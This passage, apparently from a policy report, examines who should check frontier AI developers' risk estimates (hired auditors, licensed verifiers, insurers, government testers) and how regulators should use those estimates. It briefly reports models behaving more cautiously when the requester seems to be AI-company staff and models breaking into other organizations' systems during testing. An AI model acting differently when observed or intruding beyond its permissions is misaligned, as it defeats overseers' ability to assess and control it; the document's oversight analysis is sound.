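Someone must also be able to act on better information. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories, so a truthful report could have serious consequences for one. California's Attorney General can't penalize an AI developer just because an honest reviewer finds a high risk. The EU's AI Office can order corrective measures, so a better estimate could have more effect there.

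### Who pays, who chooses and who sees what

People have proposed or adopted at least six arrangements for producing and checking AI risk estimates. The table shows how each would usually work, though a law or contract could change the details.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Usually the developer | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | Depends on the contract |
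| Licensed private verifier | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | What the licence requires | Depends on the law |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The developer picks an insurer | What the insurer demands before offering cover | Usually the insurer and developer decide |
| Mutual insurer | The developers together | The insurer they own | Members' safeguards and incidents | The members decide |
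| Government testing body | Taxpayers | The government | What the law requires or the developer agrees to | The government, within secrecy rules |
| Government-run pricing exercise | The government and insurers | The government | Insurers' own data, not the AI model | The government |

### Auditors hired by the developer

The United States has started with the first arrangement. On 29 September 2026, technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company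 is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are any standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. The accord does at least commit six large companies to an outside audit, but each company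 chooses its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old rules.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

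Anthropic uses evaluators because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some information would help attackers, and some is commercially valuable, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wants them to be experts who know how tests can go wrong. They must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

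These are good conditions, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and, as Gyges points out, can end their access. Even if no money is involved, an evaluator may hesitate to publish a finding that could make it lose the best access anyone outside the company has. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly addresses this by proposing a law that would include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing. If the law also let a public body appoint and remove evaluators, the evaluators would have much less reason to please the company.

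Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff can also lose their independence. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he describes auditors who get a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticize people who have become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Someone who doesn't work on site could also check the embedded team's conclusions.

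### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed regulatory markets, in which the government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers have to buy oversight from one of them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private regulators, they say, would be closer to the technology and would compete to find better ways of checking it.

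Gabriel Weil's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in AI Frontiers, describes three attempts to put the idea into law. Connecticut passed a law this spring that creates a pilot programme with up to five licensed verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from lawsuits. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

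Weil objects that in these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. Competition could then reward leniency instead of better tests. If one of five licensed verifiers passes models that the others would reject, developers will prefer it, and the others will lose business unless they relax their standards too.

Hadfield responds that the government would hold the verifiers to account and could revoke their licences. Gujarat's regulator had that power too, but it reviewed most audit reports only as a formality because it already considered them unreliable. A licensing authority would need its own spot checks to find out which verifiers were lenient. It could also choose which verifier checks each developer and pay the verifiers from a levy on developers. That would keep the private expertise, but verifiers would compete for the government's approval instead of the developers'.

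### Making someone pay for a low estimate

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, whereas an auditor that does so may lose its reputation. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and accepts a developer's estimate that the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year. It expects to pay out $1 million a year, but if the true chance is 1 in 100, it will pay an average of $10 million a year. This gives the insurer a strong reason to question low estimates and demand test data before it sets a price. A developer that improved its safeguards could also pay lower premiums.

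Relying on insurers to estimate risk works best for accidents they can afford to cover. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and the insurer has $10 billion. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $10 million because it can't pay out more than it has. Its premium would reflect at most 2% of the expected harm. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that underprices a rare disaster might collect premiums for decades before anyone finds out. Banks were similarly tempted to underprice the risk of loans that looked safe.

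Insurance also covers only harm for which the developer is legally liable. If victims can't prove that an AI model caused their losses, the insurer doesn't have to pay and has no reason to charge for that risk. A premium would therefore be a useful second estimate of the risk of moderate accidents, but a low premium would be weak evidence that an epidemic is unlikely.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist think ordinary lawsuits won't do this, because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

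If AI developers formed a mutual insurer, each member would have to help pay for the others' accidents, so a careful developer would have a financial reason to challenge a careless one. The members also have technical skills that most regulators lack. But they would share an interest in low premiums and light standards, especially where the worst losses would fall on the public. The largest members could write standards that suited their own products and kept out new competitors. The insurer would need directors from outside the industry, and staff who could inspect one member's secrets without passing them to another.

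### Government testers and pricing exercises

A government laboratory doesn't depend on AI developers for revenue, and it can have expertise that private evaluators lack. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the American and British testing institutes with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate. Anthropic gave them ongoing access to its systems and says their feedback helped improve its protection against misuse.

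Developers who give testers access voluntarily can limit or withdraw it. Government testers also face political pressure, because a government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race may not welcome a report that would delay a release. EPA's treatment of air pollution in 2026 shows that an agency's leaders can stop counting a harm even after its experts have spent decades learning to measure it. A testing body would be better protected from this pressure if it had a fixed budget, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a legal duty to publish its methods.

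In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that the government run an exercise in which insurers price severe AI accidents. The US government has for years made insurers do this for hypothetical terrorist attacks. For AI, officials might describe a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across several states and ask each insurer how much it would have to pay. If ten insurers gave figures between $20 billion and $60 billion, a developer that had assumed $2 billion would have to explain the difference.

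An exercise like this assumes that the disaster happens, so it estimates the size of the loss but not its probability. If the loss is $40 billion and the developer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected cost is $4 million a year. At 1 in 1,000 it is $40 million, and the insurers' figures can't show which probability is right. They would also leave out most uninsured harm. Insurers might have their own reasons to distort the result. For instance, they might exaggerate losses if they hope the government will agree to cover them. The exercise would still let someone other than the developer estimate the loss, and it wouldn't require access to any secret model.

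### What a reviewer needs

The developer should probably produce the first estimate, no matter who checks it. The developer knows the system best, and writing the estimate down forces it to state its assumptions. A reviewer then needs enough access to check whether those assumptions are true.

Checking a risk estimate requires raw test records and logs, and access to the model itself, including a version without safeguards. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. Chiodo adds that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors need above all to talk to people. For example, a written description of Anthropic's bioweapon filters would not have revealed that they were switched off for contractors, but an engineer who ran the system might have known.

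The model may also behave differently for a reviewer. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the request seemed to come from an AI company employee. A reviewer who works from a company account might therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public does. Reviewers can disguise who they are and sample conversations from ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen, so reviewers still need deliberate tests.

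The developer should register its main tests in advance, as drug companies do, and give the reviewer a dated copy of the plan. The reviewer should also keep some tests secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

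A second estimate is more useful if the people making it haven't seen the first. Suppose a developer thinks attackers get past its filters 1% of the time. A reviewer who would otherwise have said 5% might see that figure, doubt their own judgement and settle on 2%. If the two sides work separately and exchange results afterwards, they can see how far they disagree and look for the cause.

Separate estimates also make it possible to check whether the developer's figures are consistently lower than the reviewers'. If neither side were biased, the developer's figure should be the lower one about half the time. In 20 independent comparisons, it would be lower 16 times or more by chance less than 1% of the time. Such a result would show that the gap was not random, but it wouldn't prove that the developer was wrong, because the reviewers might be too pessimistic. Supervisors in Germany could have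 compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower in this way.

Reviewers must then be able to publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis under the new terms, but it can still remove confidential information. Amodei has said that the company may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this settles the matter, because redactions "are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one." It would be better if an outsider, such as a judge or a government official with the necessary security clearance, decided disputed cases. Regulators could also receive the unredacted version, even if the public did not.

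Finally, reviewers depend on employees who are willing to tell them when something is missing. An internal hotline is not enough if the complaint is about senior management. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if those employees' work involves assessing or managing such risks. An outside evaluator, or an engineer on another team who noticed a broken filter, might not qualify. A broader law would protect anyone, including contractors, who gave evidence to a regulator or an appointed reviewer, and would override confidentiality agreements for that purpose.

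### Security, cost, delay and the shortage of reviewers

Companies can reasonably worry that each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. The embedded arrangement limits this risk because METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and the model never leaves. At least 200 employees can already read the company's unredacted risk report, so six evaluators add about 3% to that group. Access to the most sensitive information, such as the model's weights, needs tighter limits, but a reviewer can run most tests without being able to copy the weights.

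Thorough reviews would cost little compared with what is at stake. Suppose each of the six companies in the accord needs a review costing $20 million a year, for a total of $120 million. If avoiding a death is worth $14.2 million, the reviews would justify their cost by preventing about eight or nine expected deaths a year. Lowering the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people by 1 in 118,000 would achieve this. The reviews would prevent deaths only if somebody acted on the findings. A levy proportional to revenue would keep the burden on small developers low. At 0.1%, a company with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000.

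Delay is a more serious objection. Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July, but METR published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after that cutoff. A developer that had to wait that long before every release would lose a great deal, and so would its customers. But a review that arrives three months after a release can't prevent an accident in the meantime. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait by starting during training and spending the last weeks before release on what had changed. A deadline for the reviewer would also help, provided the developer had an equally firm deadline for handing over the data.

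The lack of skilled reviewers is the hardest problem to solve quickly. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Few people have the skills for this, and many of those who do could earn more by building models. Those who become reviewers may hope to work for a developer later, which gives them another reason not to offend one.

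Higher pay, funded by a levy, would attract more reviewers. A ban on joining a company soon after reviewing it would reduce conflicts of interest but put off some candidates. In the meantime, reviewers can concentrate on the few assumptions that affect the result most. If a low estimate depends mainly on a filter that stops 99% of attacks, a small team that spends two months attacking the filter will learn more than a large one that reads the whole report. Gujarat's engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones.

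## What a developer's estimate should be allowed to change

Suppose a developer and an independent reviewer both conclude, in good faith, that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A regulator still has to decide whether to use that estimate to excuse the developer from a safeguard, or only to help identify which safeguards matter most. Officials can give even an honest estimate too much weight, so they need rules for using estimates as well as for checking them.

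### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee say in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that government, advised by researchers and accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and what safeguards those risks require.

The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. Two others are that developers needn't provide safety evidence before a release and that officials lack the power to restrict or halt one. A threshold is of little use unless developers must show that their models meet it and officials can act on the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but the committee points out that it isn't a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. No one is required to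 act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does.

The government's formal reply should come by mid-January if it has two months to respond, as it did for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he set out four principles to a group of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles are human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that they echoed much of the committee's report. But the principles don't cover how much risk is too much, or who decides. An outside expert could confirm that a model's risk was 1 in 10,000 a year without anyone having decided whether that was acceptable.

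Britain may not decide soon what a developer's estimate should be allowed to change. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from September, the government said existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want a deal with other countries before they introduce a dedicated AI law.

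Koessler and colleagues describe three main methods for a government that does want to set a limit. It could look at the risks people already accept (such as those of driving), copy the limits in other industries, or weigh the costs and benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied existing limits, but these differ so much between industries and countries that someone still has to choose which to copy. No calculation can settle that choice, which is a good reason for elected politicians to make it.

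Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing its results, that the risk was acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues warn that this also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

Whoever sets the limit also has to specify which dangers count together. American rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Without a combined limit, an AI developer could divide its risk into ten categories of 1 in 20,000 each. Every category would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the total would be 1 in 2,000.

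### Letting a number inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them, at least until the estimates become more reliable. A company would also consider expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as several layers of protection. If an estimate later exceeded the acceptable level, the company might have to stop, or it might only have to tell its board or the regulator, ask for permission to continue, or run more tests with outsiders.

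Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might keep a capability threshold even after estimating that it permits too much risk, because the capability is very useful or the estimate looks unreliable. Either reason could be sound, and this discretion is sensible when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But it also lets a company dismiss a high estimate as unreliable and then rely on a low one made in the same way, getting its preferred answer both times. A regulator can prevent this by deciding beforehand what a low estimate is allowed to change.

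### Safeguards that no estimate can waive

The simplest rule is a minimum requirement that applies whatever the developer thinks the risk is. A regulator could require every large developer to report serious incidents, protect its models from theft and let outsiders test them. The output floor in bank regulation works similarly. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal that needs no probability. An engineer can check a design against that goal without estimating how often each part will fail.

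*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The idea comes from nuclear facilities and from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A laboratory at the highest level must keep its airlocks even if its staff calculate that an escape is unlikely.

Minimum requirements make some developers pay for protection they don't need. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million a year for each model and apply to 20 models, of which only two would be dangerous without them. Developers then spend $180 million a year protecting harmless models. The requirements could still be worth the money. If each dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the safeguards halve that chance, they prevent an average of $1 billion of damage a year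 for $200 million.

Keeping the requirements up to date is harder. A law that specified one kind of filter might still require it after every serious attacker had learned to get past it. The regulator can avoid some of this problem by specifying a result instead, such as that skilled testers must fail to get instructions for a weapon in 500 hours of trying.

The minimum safeguards also need a trigger that the developer can't dispute. If they apply only to models that the developer itself considers dangerous, it can still avoid them by estimating that the risk is low. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, though Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

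### Adding safeguards more easily than removing them

A regulator could also require new safeguards quickly when a developer's estimate supports them, but allow safeguards to be removed only after a long review. This difference can be justified when removing a needed safeguard would do more harm than adding an unnecessary one.

Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year. If it is needed, switching it off raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The filter is therefore worth keeping unless there is less than a 5% chance that it is needed. A developer that shows with 80% confidence that the filter is unnecessary hasn't shown enough to justify removing it. For the same reason, a 5% chance that the filter is needed is enough to justify adding it.

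The argument depends on those figures. At $2 billion a year, the filter wouldn't be worth having even if it were certainly needed. The one-way rule makes sense only when wrongly removing a safeguard would cost much more than keeping an unnecessary one.

Such a rule could also discourage developers from looking for problems. A developer that suspects its model has a dangerous ability may choose not to test for it, because a bad result would lead to a safeguard that it could rarely remove. The mild first steps that Koessler and colleagues suggest would help, since a high estimate would initially lead only to more tests. The regulator could also let a safeguard lapse after six months if the developer had reported the problem voluntarily and further tests didn't confirm it. This would sometimes remove a safeguard too early, but the regulator would hear about more problems.

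### Using the upper end of the range

Suppose the acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer's central estimate is 1 in 100,000, but its uncertainty range goes up to 1 in 1,000. The model passes with a tenfold margin on the central estimate but fails by a factor of ten on the upper bound.

The average of the possible values may also exceed the limit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 1,000, and the possible values form a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten. The average risk is then about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the central estimate of 1 in 100,000, because a few very high values outweigh many low ones. The true risk also has about a 21% chance of being over the limit. A regulator who saw only the central estimate would not know the average or the chance that the risk is over the limit.

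Using the upper bound protects the public when an estimate is too low, but it also blocks models that are in fact safe. In this case, the model's true risk would be within the limit about four times in five. The regulator must also choose how cautious to be. If it used a bound that the true risk had only a 1% chance of exceeding, that bound would be about 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues treat this choice as a value judgement about how many dangerous models a society will let through to avoid blocking safe ones.

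A developer can manipulate the range as easily as the central estimate. An overconfident developer will pass with a narrow range, while a rival that admits how little it knows will fail because its range is wide. Experts who reviewed the 1975 reactor study found that its ranges were far too narrow, an error that can occur without dishonesty.

The regulator can partly correct for overconfidence by asking for ranges on things it can check, such as how often testers will get past a filter next month. If a developer gives 100 ranges and says it is 90% confident in each, about 90 should contain the right answer. If only 60 do, the regulator has good reason to widen the developer's other ranges. The correction is less reliable for catastrophes, because someone can be good at predicting filter failures and still know little about epidemics.

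### Counting missing evidence against the developer

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act already denies developers an exemption they can't support. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) similarly says developers will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

A regulator can put this into practice by assigning a pessimistic default to each missing figure and letting the developer replace it with evidence. Suppose again that an attacker makes a serious attempt once in ten years, and that one attempt in ten succeeds with the model's help. If the developer hasn't tested its filters, the regulator assumes that they never work, so the estimated risk is 1 in 100 a year. If testers make 30 realistic attacks and none gets through, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the filters fail no more than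 about 10% of the time, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. After 300 attacks without a failure, the maximum failure rate drops to about 1% and the estimated risk to about 1 in 10,000. More testing can therefore lower the estimate, provided that the testers are as skilled as real attackers.

Developers shouldn't be expected to provide all of the missing evidence. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and with what resources. It would be unfair to penalize a developer for not knowing how many terrorist groups want a virus. The government should supply that figure, confidentially if necessary.

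Pessimistic defaults can also compound to produce an absurd result. If a calculation multiplies three figures that are each ten times too high, the result is 1,000 times too high. A regulator that already uses cautious defaults should hesitate to add another large margin. If the law required developers to rule out every danger with certainty, none could comply, so they would gain nothing by testing.

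### Refusing to count competitors' weaker safeguards

If a regulator lets each new generation of models add 20% to the risk from the models already on the market, the risk after ten generations will be about six times what it was at the start. The regulator could prevent this by measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year before any AI system had the ability in question. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on added risk should be an absolute amount instead of a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

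With a fixed baseline, a developer couldn't use a rival's poor safeguards as a reason to ask for lighter ones. Anthropic's argument that customers may then move to a less careful company is a serious objection.

If the same regulator oversees both companies, it should make the careless one improve. The argument is harder to answer when the rival is abroad or has already released its model for anyone to download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so British law can't reach them directly. A regulator may sometimes have to relax a requirement for this reason, but it should do so for every developer at once and publish its reasons, because a company would profit from granting itself the exception.

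The careful company would still be at a disadvantage until the regulator acted. International agreement would solve the problem better, which is a point in favour of the British government's approach. But developers will keep choosing their own limits during the negotiations.

### Estimates that expire

An estimate can be right when a developer makes it and wrong a year later. Suppose a filter fails 1% of the time today, and its failure rate doubles every four months as attackers share their methods. In a year, it will fail 8% of the time. If the regulator excused the developer from another safeguard because of the 1% figure, that exemption should expire after a fixed period, such as six months. It should end sooner if the developer gives the model powerful new tools or somebody finds a reliable way past the filter.

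If 20 models need renewal twice a year and each review takes three people one month, renewals would require ten full-time staff. That is more than a quarter of the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit in July. A regulator with too few staff may start approving renewals automatically, and the expiry date would then protect nobody. It could instead do a full review only when something important has changed, and examine a random sample of the rest.

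The period an estimate covers needs care too. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit based on harm within 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A developer might honestly report a low risk for each year because most of the harm would come later.

Expiry doesn't work for models that people can download, since a developer can't take back the copies. The British committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap. For such a release, the regulator should consider the risk over as long as people might use the model, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 500 over 20 years.

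### When there are more incidents than the developer predicted

A regulator could make developers predict how many smaller failures they will have, and penalize them if there are many more than predicted. Banks face a similar test based on how often their losses exceed their trading models' forecasts. Suppose a developer predicts ten serious filter failures a year, and the penalty starts at 16. If the prediction is right, the developer will still be penalized by chance in about 5% of years. If the true average is 20, it will be penalized in about 84% of years. Smaller failures, unlike catastrophes, are common enough for the test to work.

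The penalty could be a fine, a wider safety margin on the developer's future estimates, or a period when it can't use its own estimates to ask for lighter safeguards. A fine alone might not be enough, because a company could treat it as a cost of getting lighter safeguards.

The developer that searches hardest for failures will find the most. Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. If a regulator simply penalized each incident, Anthropic would have done better not to look. A regulator could instead set a minimum standard for these searches and make the penalty much heavier when an outsider finds the incident first.

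A developer could also avoid the penalty by predicting 50 failures. To prevent this, a high prediction has to lead to stronger safeguards. The penalty then gives the developer a reason to predict more failures than it expects, while the added safeguards give it a reason to predict fewer. If the regulator balances these incentives, they roughly cancel out and the developer does best by predicting the number it expects. Finding that balance would take several years of data, and the rules might have to change as models do.

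### What a rule would have to achieve

For some decisions, a regulator can start without the developer's estimate. In a break-even analysis, officials calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ size of the harm

If a rule costs $2 billion a year and the harm would be $1 trillion, the rule pays for itself if it cuts the annual probability of that harm by 0.2 percentage points. Officials only need to judge whether the rule would cut it by more than that, which is easier than estimating the exact probability.

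The developer's estimate can still matter. If the total risk is only 1 in 10,000 a year, no rule can reduce it by 1 in 500. If the rule would remove only a tenth of the risk, the risk has to be at least 2% a year for the rule to be worthwhile. A dispute over the size of the reduction affects the decision only if the plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1 in 500, or 0.2%, as they would if they ran from 0.01% to 1% but not if they ran from 1% to 5%.

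Supporters of a rule can abuse this method too. If they say the harm would be $100 trillion, the required cut in risk falls to 0.002 percentage points, and almost any rule seems worth having. Officials should therefore have to explain how the rule would prevent the harm, and why a cheaper one wouldn't do the same.

### Would developers stop measuring?

A developer has less reason to estimate risk carefully if a low estimate can never loosen its requirements. A serious testing programme might cost $30 million a year. A developer that faces the same requirements whatever it finds could save most of that money by testing less, and the regulator would then know less about the model. Banks made the same complaint about the output floor, which limits how far their own risk models can lower their capital requirements.

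AI regulators could make certain tests a condition of release, as drug regulators do. But a developer that tests only because it must will probably stop at the required tests. Regulators also need developers to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, which is hard to require by rule.

It therefore makes sense to relax some requirements beyond the minimum when a developer has good evidence. Basing this decision on the upper bound of the developer's risk estimate rewards it for reducing uncertainty. Suppose one developer estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 with an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. A second has tested its model much more thoroughly and estimates 1 in 50,000 with an upper bound of 1 in 12,000. If the limit for the upper bound is 1 in 10,000, only the second developer passes, even though its central estimate is twice as high.

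A regulator can also reward accuracy directly, with a score that is best on average when the developer reports what it believes. One common method takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result, so a lower score is better. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that testers will break a filter this month. It should expect an average score of 0.09 if it reports 10%, 0.098 if it reports 1%, and 0.13 if it reports 30%.

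The developer gains little from honesty, though. If each hundredth of a point were worth $1 million, it would lose only about $800,000 by reporting 1% instead of 10%, so it would still report 1% if that saved it $50 million in safeguards. Scores work best on questions that don't directly decide which safeguards apply. For example, the regulator could ask for many small predictions about test results and give the most accurate developers faster reviews or more time before their estimates expire. The auditors in Gujarat, whose pay depended on accuracy, had a similar incentive.

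Dividing the work can also weaken the temptation. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as obtaining the materials or releasing the weapon. Someone who estimates only one step has less power to push the total below a limit. But separate assessors may all miss a cause that affects several steps at once, so another team would have to examine the whole sequence.

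A developer can earn lighter oversight only through the parts of its estimate that somebody can check. If its filters have withstood 300 realistic attacks, the regulator should relax some of its oversight of the filters. But testing the model can't show how many people would want to start an epidemic, so if the developer claims that hardly anyone would, the regulator should use its own figure.
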